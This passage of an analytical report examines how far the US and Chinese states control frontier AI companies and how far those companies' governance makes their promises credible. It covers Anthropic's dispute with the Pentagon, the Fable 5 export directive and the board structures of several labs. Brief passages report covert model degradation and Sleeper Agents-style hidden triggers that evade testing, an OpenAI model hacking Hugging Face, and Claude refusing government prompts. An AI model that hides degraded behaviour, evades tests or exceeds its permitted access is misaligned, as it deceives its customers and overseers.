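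On the other reading, the firms are contractors, and their home state stays in the background but has the final say. The sanctions on the court, Neuberger's request to Microsoft, Trump's call to Musk and Musk's insistence that the president decides about Starshield all support this reading. The East India Company's directors came to claim their powers as rights, whereas Musk said in November that he did not want to make decisions that could cost lives and that the government should be responsible for them. By Srivastava's test, he treats the power as the state's. He may still have used it, though, and he disclaimed it when blame for Ukrainian deaths was at stake.

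The contractor reading fits Microsoft well. Its boldest decision, against Unit 8200, relied on published terms, and the client could go elsewhere. The reading fits Starlink less well, because no other network could replace it. That gave Musk's decisions their force more than any claim to rule did. Altman reports that Ukraine is developing its own satellite system, but Ukrainian officials accept that it will not come close to replacing Starlink.

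The Starlink episodes also suggest that withdrawing a service can require fewer people to agree than granting it. Ukraine needed both Musk and Trump to agree before it could use Starlink over Russia, but either man may have been able to reduce Starshield's speed alone, and each could blame the other. The American government could probably overrule SpaceX, since the service improved after Trump's call, but more than a week passed before it did. Ukraine controlled neither the company nor the government, so it was about equally exposed whichever had given the order.

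So Ukraine would have needed assurances from both SpaceX and Washington to be protected against the White House and against a company that acted first. In his letter to Musk, Himes asked whether SpaceX had made the changes on its own or an American official had directed them. A written order to SpaceX, or proof that there was none, would settle much of the dispute over October 2026.

### What the cases can show about AI

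A ministry that reaches an AI model over the internet is in much the same position as a Starshield user, and it may have nobody to sue if it relies on someone else's contract. These cases provide evidence about that dependence, including that a supplier can act quickly and that legislators are slow to respond.

These cases show less about customers who hold a copy of a model on their own machines. SpaceX can stop serving a terminal because it owns the satellites, but an AI company cannot switch off a model file it has handed over. An AI customer may also be able to switch to another laboratory, as Unit 8200 could switch to another cloud provider. Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink.

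All of these cases also involve a company providing, limiting or withdrawing a service. Neither company had built something that could itself do grave harm to other countries, so the cases cannot show whether a home state could stop a frontier AI company from building such a thing. Microsoft's early detection of the Russian malware is more relevant to that problem, since it shows that private analysts may notice a danger before governments do.

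A deliberately weakened AI system would also be harder for a customer to detect than a limit on Starshield. Ukrainian units could measure the Starshield cap within days, because the signal dropped at the same speed each time. An AI company could make its model slightly worse at certain tasks, and the customer might blame the errors on the difficulty of the work. SpaceX denied a limit that Ukraine said it could measure every day. An AI company could deny a decline in quality much more easily, and an honest company would find it harder to prove that quality had not declined.

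## How far do the United States and China control their AI companies?

Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, so a foreign government that wants a home state to guarantee a company's promise will usually have to ask Washington or Beijing. The guarantee is only as reliable as the home government's power over the company. A government might be able to stop a company from offering a model, compel it to supply one, inspect what it is building, or punish it for refusing, but having one of these powers does not guarantee having the others. In 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw its newest models within hours, but could not get the company to drop two restrictions from a contract.

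### What American law allows

The simplest way for the US government to put pressure on AI companies is as a customer. In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI. A customer that size can ask for changes to a product, but it has little power over a company that is willing to lose the sale.

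Congress has also passed two laws that let the Pentagon shut out suppliers it considers dangerous. One, from 2011, is a defence statute, and the other, from 2018, applies across federal procurement, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The 2011 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, while the 2018 law refers to "any person". A company challenges a designation under the 2011 law in an ordinary federal trial court. Under the 2018 law, it has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

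The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of their other work. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used it to make developers of the largest AI models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office. No court has decided whether the act would let the government demand an AI model on terms its maker rejects.

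Export controls restrict the technology that foreigners may receive, even inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has used these controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court, so the government can act quickly and companies have difficulty contesting its decisions.

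None of these laws makes a company ask permission before it trains a model.

### Anthropic's two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history behind Anthropic's case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding each time. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contract. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical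 way to make the Pentagon comply.

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was to run for two years. That autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

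Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow any lawful use. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. A good argument for his position is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and that voters can remove the politicians in charge of it but cannot remove Amodei.

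Michael gave more specific reasons. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could phone the company during an operation to ask for an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

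In Pettit's terms, the Pentagon feared dominium, a private company's power over public decisions. Anthropic feared imperium, the state's power over people, because a government with enough AI could watch or kill people who had no say in its decisions. The contractual limits were weak evidence of dominium, because the Pentagon had knowingly agreed to them and could buy from someone else. A power to halt a model during a battle would be much stronger evidence, and much of the litigation was about whether Anthropic had any such power.

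Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon, in a social media post, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

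The company received the Pentagon's formal notices, one under each law, on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic lost non-military business because of the announcements. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would eliminate between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Lin attributed the company's continued health to her March order suspending the measures.

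### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. Within three weeks, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court. In April, three appeals judges in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

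On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the 2011 law, which Congress had written with hostile saboteurs in mind, did not apply to the company.

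The government's technical argument changed during the case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it. The government did not rebut this and instead argued that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version, and that officials had not explained why testing would miss a problem.

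Her point is a fair criticism of the government's paperwork, but testing may be less reassuring than it sounds. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. A company that wanted to hide a restriction from a customer's tests would have a reasonable chance of succeeding. That applies to every AI supplier, though, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

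The remaining difference was trust, which officials said Anthropic had lost through its hostility in the press. Lin inferred that they wanted to make an example of the company. Michael had continued negotiating after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and other agencies had since discussed using its new model, Mythos. Lin also thought Hegseth's threat to declare the company essential under the Defense Production Act contradicted the claim that it was dangerous.

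The last inference is weaker than the others. A supplier can be both essential and untrustworthy, as Ukraine has found with Starlink, and depending on a supplier is one reason to worry about its reservations. The timing is harder for the government to explain. Officials wrote their justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and the Pentagon's records contain no earlier concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital vendor reserves control over lawful uses. But Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor, which would end that uncertainty.

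The Washington panel took up that concern on 25 September and upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions.

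The majority therefore thought it made no difference that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivery, because the company decides during training what the model will refuse. Lin had treated one of the refusals as a minor fault. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode can suggest that Anthropic is a cooperative supplier or that its product may refuse instructions, and which of these matters depends partly on the law a court applies.

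The majority also excused the Pentagon for skipping the notice that the 2018 law requires. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges considered this a harmless error. Anthropic's later petition quotes their reasoning that a hearing "would not have affected" the decision. This reasoning is uncomfortable because an official who has already made up his mind can always say that a hearing would not have changed it.

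Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" and noted that Congress wrote the law for hostile nations and other bad actors, Courthouse News reported. The majority relied on the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which it took to mean "arrange, operate, or control". That reading covers many honest suppliers, because anyone who designs a product arranges how it works. The phrase ends a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, which supports Henderson's narrower reading. But in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" rather than "adversary", the word in the earlier law, which supports the majority.

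The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin thought it was responding to Anthropic's public criticism, while the Washington majority thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Their legal conclusions do not directly conflict, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's. By late 2026 the Pentagon could therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but it could not stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. The rest of the government could keep buying from Anthropic.

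On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the law, as the majority reads it, "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

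Neither court decided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. An AI company could also thwart such an order more easily than a steel mill could, because the military would need the company's engineers to retrain the model, and they could do the work slowly or badly.

### The order that shut down Fable 5

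The government had much less trouble stopping Anthropic from supplying a model. On 12 June 2026, it sent the company an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was cutting off every customer from both models. It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The directive did not mention American users, but in effect it suspended the models for them too.

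The directive did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company said that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, that rival models could find them too, and that by this standard nobody could release a new model. It added that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair process set out in law.

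This is one side's account. The government may have had information that it did not share with Anthropic, and a safeguard that has failed in a small way can later fail in a larger one. But Anthropic could not answer a case it had not seen, and the limits on judicial review made a quick hearing unlikely. It complied under protest. The suspension ended some time that summer, and on 1 September 9to5Mac reported the release of Claude Fable 5.1, a new model in the same line.

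The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. The directive also shows that the US government can cut off an American company's foreign customers from a model without warning, even if they have done nothing wrong.

### How American companies influence the state

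Companies also try to influence the government that regulates them. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and OpenAI spent about $1.8 million, roughly seven times its 2023 total. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new political group, Leading the Future, which started with over $100 million in commitments to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

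It is hard to tell how much influence the money buys. Many technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Musk's spending did not stop Trump from threatening his contracts a few months later. The companies also disagree with one another, so legislators who oppose one firm may find support from its rival. Still, a candidate who wants to restrain the industry must now expect tens of millions of dollars in opposing advertisements, and some may avoid the subject as a result.

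AI companies probably get more influence from the military's reliance on a few suppliers than from their donations. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the Pentagon replaced it, even though he said he had many other vendors and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of his announcement about Anthropic. Anthropic had needed 18 months of vetting to get its top-secret clearance. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's best model.

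This influence depends on how far the supplier is ahead of its competitors. With three or four laboratories at a similar level, the Pentagon can drop one without losing much, which may be why it could be so harsh in February. If one company had had a model that nobody could match, Hegseth would have had more reason to accept its terms.

### Control of Chinese companies

China's government has more ways to direct its companies than the US government does, and it rarely faces open resistance when it uses them. Share ownership is a poor guide to how much control it has. The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that large private firms and state-owned firms in China have similar access to markets, subsidies and officials, and similar roles in carrying out government policy. They found that 95 of the 100 largest private firms had a founder or controller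 who had belonged to a body such as a people's congress. On their account, the state has less control over its own enterprises, and more over private firms, than its shareholdings suggest.

The Chinese Communist Party has organisations inside many private companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work together, and company law requires firms to provide for these organisations' activities. Party committees in state-owned firms help to make major decisions. In private firms their formal task is to see that the company follows the law and party policy, and outsiders seldom learn how much more they do.

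The state also holds special management shares, small stakes of usually about 1 per cent that carry unusual rights. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund that the internet regulator had set up, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance says this has no bearing on its business outside China. The state's director cannot outvote the other two, but he hears what the company is planning, and they know that he reports to people who can close their business.

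Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register services that could influence public opinion. They test the model against banks of questions and submit the results, and officials may ask about its training data and algorithms. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The official test standard focuses heavily on political content and requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only for research. Officials can therefore use registration to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but not to find out what a laboratory is training for its own use.

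China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is the basis for many Western warnings about Chinese firms. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law. Lawyers disagree about how much this adds to older duties, and another article requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. Little is publicly known about how often officials have used the law. A foreign customer of a Chinese AI company cannot find out whether its data went to an intelligence agency, and the company would have to keep the request secret.

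Chinese officials have also stopped companies without an elaborate legal case. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. His payments company, Ant Group, was due to list its shares on 5 November and raise over $34 billion, which would have been the largest listing in history. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange halted the listing the next day. In April 2021 Alibaba accepted a fine of 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

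The regulators had legitimate reasons to worry, because Ant arranged a huge volume of loans and left most of the risk to banks. But they had known this for years and had let the company grow. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, explains such swings in *High Wire* (2024). Regulators hesitate to restrain an industry that the top leadership favours. When the leaders show displeasure, agencies hurry to demonstrate loyalty and go too far. This scares investors and growth suffers, so the leaders signal that the agencies should relax. In February 2025 Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, were in the audience when Xi Jinping met private business leaders.

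China has so far been lenient with its AI companies. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have required generative AI to produce only true and accurate content, which no developer could have guaranteed, and the regulator softened this requirement in the final version. Zhang's account suggests that this leniency could end abruptly if China's leaders became alarmed.

Chinese authorities already seem to regard AI researchers as a national asset. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. The report relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether officials or the owner made the rule. The case of Manus, the maker of an AI agent, is better documented. Manus began as a Chinese start-up and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, but the move did not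 put the work it had done in China beyond the Chinese government's reach. When Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the sale complied with Chinese law on technology exports and overseas investment.

### The two states compared

| Can the state... | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a company from offering a model? | Yes, at least through export controls, as with Fable 5 | Yes, by refusing registration or closing the service |
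| Compel a company to supply or change one? | Uncertain. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not | Probably. The law requires help with intelligence work, and firms seldom refuse openly |
| Inspect what a company is building? | The Pentagon tests what it buys. Other federal testing is mostly voluntary | Officials see tests of public services, but research models need no registration |
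| Punish a company? | Yes, through lost contracts, fines and prosecution | Yes, through fines, halted listings and pressure on founders |
| Act quickly? | Within hours in June 2026 | Within days against Ant, after years of leniency |
| Lose to the company in court? | Yes, as in San Francisco, though export controls are hard to challenge | Companies may sue agencies, but leading technology firms have generally accepted their penalties |

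The common description of Chinese AI companies as arms of the state and American ones as independent is only partly true. A Chinese founder who receives an order has no free press to appeal to and little chance of beating the leadership in court, and everyone in the industry remembers what happened to Ma. But Chinese firms do negotiate with the state. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to hand over customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and Manus's founders tried to leave China. Like American companies, Chinese ones do much of what they do to make money.

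The second half of the claim is weaker than it was a few years ago. In 2025 the American government took about a tenth of Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. It can have a frontier model switched off by sending a letter. If a company refuses the Pentagon's terms, the president may tell the whole government to stop buying from it. But American companies have a realistic chance of resisting in public. Anthropic sued, won an order within three weeks, and went on criticising the Pentagon while selling to other agencies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

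The United States and China differ more in whether a company can contest an order than in whether the state can give one. For a foreign government seeking an assurance, each system has an advantage and a drawback. If Washington promised to keep an American company within some limit, the company could ask a judge to suspend the order enforcing it. Beijing could enforce the same limit with less delay, but if it changed its mind, nobody could take it to court, and a Chinese company could not safely make the change public.

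Inspection is the weak point in both countries. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic tested Fable 5 with American and British officials for weeks before its release. These checks depend heavily on what the companies choose to show. Either government would need to know what unreleased models its companies have before it could vouch for them.

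## Do AI companies have internal checks that make their promises credible?

A government that cannot see inside an AI company has to rely partly on the company's word. Deudney trusts republics more than autocracies as parties to mutual restraint because people inside republics can stop their leaders. A company could earn similar trust if someone inside it could overrule the chief executive and the chief executive could not remove that person. Boards of directors exist partly for this purpose, since they hire and dismiss chief executives, but their independence depends on who chooses the directors. The credibility of promises about dangerous AI also depends on who can stop a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) and whether an outsider can sue if nobody does.

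### OpenAI's board before and after November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. It later set up a profit-making subsidiary to raise more money, but left the charity's board in charge. The directors had a duty to the charity's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, so on paper they were an unusually strong check.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no example. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Many had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued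 OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown of trust and found no dispute over product safety, so this is not a clear case of a safety check failing. But the directors had full legal authority to dismiss him and still could not make the decision last, because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

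OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about a quarter of the shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The foundation appoints and removes the corporation's directors, who choose the chief executive. But at the start, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, including Altman, the chief executive, so the foundation's directors were mostly overseeing themselves.

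The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the foundation's safety and security committee. His committee can halt the release of a model, but it is less clear that it can halt training. OpenAI's managers can halt training themselves. After one of the company's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said OpenAI had at least partly stopped to deal with the problem, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

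OpenAI's outside enforcers are the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and set conditions for the company's reorganisation. OpenAI cannot dismiss these public officials, but it can ask them to loosen the conditions. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

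### Anthropic's trust after the listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to consider the public interest. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that it thought this was not enough because the form does not make directors answer to the public. It therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and elect some of its directors.

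AI Lab Watch objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish Anthropic's trust, under terms the company had not published. A law paper that Fortune described in June 2026 judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but also criticized investors' power to end it. The LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

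The trust's influence on the board also grew slowly. The business ethicist Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026. By October one of their four seats was vacant, so the board had three trust appointees and three other directors. Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, and The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) put its value at $2.01 trillion at the start of trading. The listing gave the founders a new power. In August The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported that they would get extra votes for the first time. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the arrangement:

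- The trust holds one Class T share, which elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one Class F share, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.
- Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' voting power. But Amodei does not control the Class F share alone, because each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

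The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To remove him, it would have to persuade the directors it elected or replace them with people willing to do it. Those directors could also order management to stop a training run, which the trustees could not do themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the earlier critics were also right, the listing moved that power from investors to insiders. This would protect the trust from shareholders who want faster growth but leave it exposed to the founders it is meant to check. The employees, who received a class of shares with votes on a few matters, would decide whether the founders could overrule the trust.

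The trust may also lack the knowledge to judge a dangerous model. Anthropic lists AI safety among its trustees' fields of expertise, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names four trustees with other backgrounds: the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were a pharmaceutical executive and a former White House official.

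Nasdaq doesn't require companies like Anthropic, where one holder controls the election of the board, to have an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of CEO Dario Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

The founders' extra votes begin to lapse once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. The trust would then keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. This plans for the distant future better than most companies do, which matters for any promise meant to last decades.

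Outsiders have little power to enforce Anthropic's public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a listed public benefit corporation for neglecting its duty to balance interests if they hold 2 per cent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore allowed more people to sue, but judges defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. People harmed by a model cannot sue under this rule unless they own enough shares. The blogger Vonk (2026) observes in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic has deliberately disabled shareholder oversight, which leaves oversight by governments.

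### Founders whom nobody can outvote

Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls about 60 per cent of the votes. Meta's directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, in 2026. xAI had started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. At both Meta and SpaceX, one person can make a promise and withdraw it, and no colleague has the votes to stop him.

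Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis can slow a project, but his superiors can overrule or replace him.

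| Company | Who appoints and removes the chief executive | Who can stop a training run | What outsiders can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Managers and the board. The foundation's safety committee can halt releases | Two attorneys general can enforce the conditions of 2025 |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Managers and the board | Larger shareholders can sue over the balancing duty |
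| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect | Zuckerberg | Little beyond ordinary shareholder suits |
| SpaceX (xAI) | The board, which Musk's votes elect | Musk | Little beyond ordinary shareholder suits |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management appoints Hassabis, and Alphabet's board appoints Pichai | Hassabis, his superiors and Alphabet's board | Little beyond ordinary shareholder suits |

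A founder who controls the company can help it keep a costly promise, because investors cannot force the founder to break it. But a foreign government would then depend on the founder's goodwill, much as a slave in Philip Pettit's example depends on a kindly master who remains free to mistreat him.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. This was one of the clearest promises of restraint that any frontier company had made. Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei about the Pentagon's contract terms. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, the new version no longer commits it to pause. The company does promise to publish regular reports on its models' risks and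 a plan for improving safety.

Anthropic had hoped that its example would lead competitors to make similar commitments and governments to turn them into law. By 2026 it had concluded that if it stopped work alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It also found that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thought the change understandable. But he worried that if there were no fixed points at which work must stop, the danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

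The timing supports a harsher reading. A promise to pause requires little sacrifice while models are weak, and Anthropic dropped this one as models were becoming dangerous. Anthropic's board could change the policy without any outsider's consent, and the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the directors. But unlike the American states of 1787, Anthropic had accepted a limit without getting anything in return, so abandoning it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a mutual agreement.

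Other companies have also qualified or withdrawn promises. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Two months later OpenAI reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Anthropic's founders told prospective investors that the company keeps the option of moving more slowly for safety's sake, even if it loses ground to competitors. Vonk reports that their example was a model they had held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. According to Mowshowitz, however, the company will not slow the whole frontier by itself and wants the industry to act together. Because management decides each time whether to slow down, a foreign government can learn from this option what the founders value, but not what they will do.

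### What employees can do

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could overturn a decision by its board. Employees can also leave in protest. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The two leaders of the team resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" before moving to Anthropic.

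In July 2026, Leike signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies. It had more than 1,100 signatories at launch, and Mowshowitz soon counted 1,224. The signatories warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and said that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace such research. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request, because the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

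Counts based on LinkedIn staff numbers suggest that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, though the Google figure may include only part of the company. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. This support from management gave the letter more influence in Washington but made it weaker evidence that employees can check management, since they risked little by publicly agreeing with their bosses. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording too mild. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague and that this had helped attract so many signatures.

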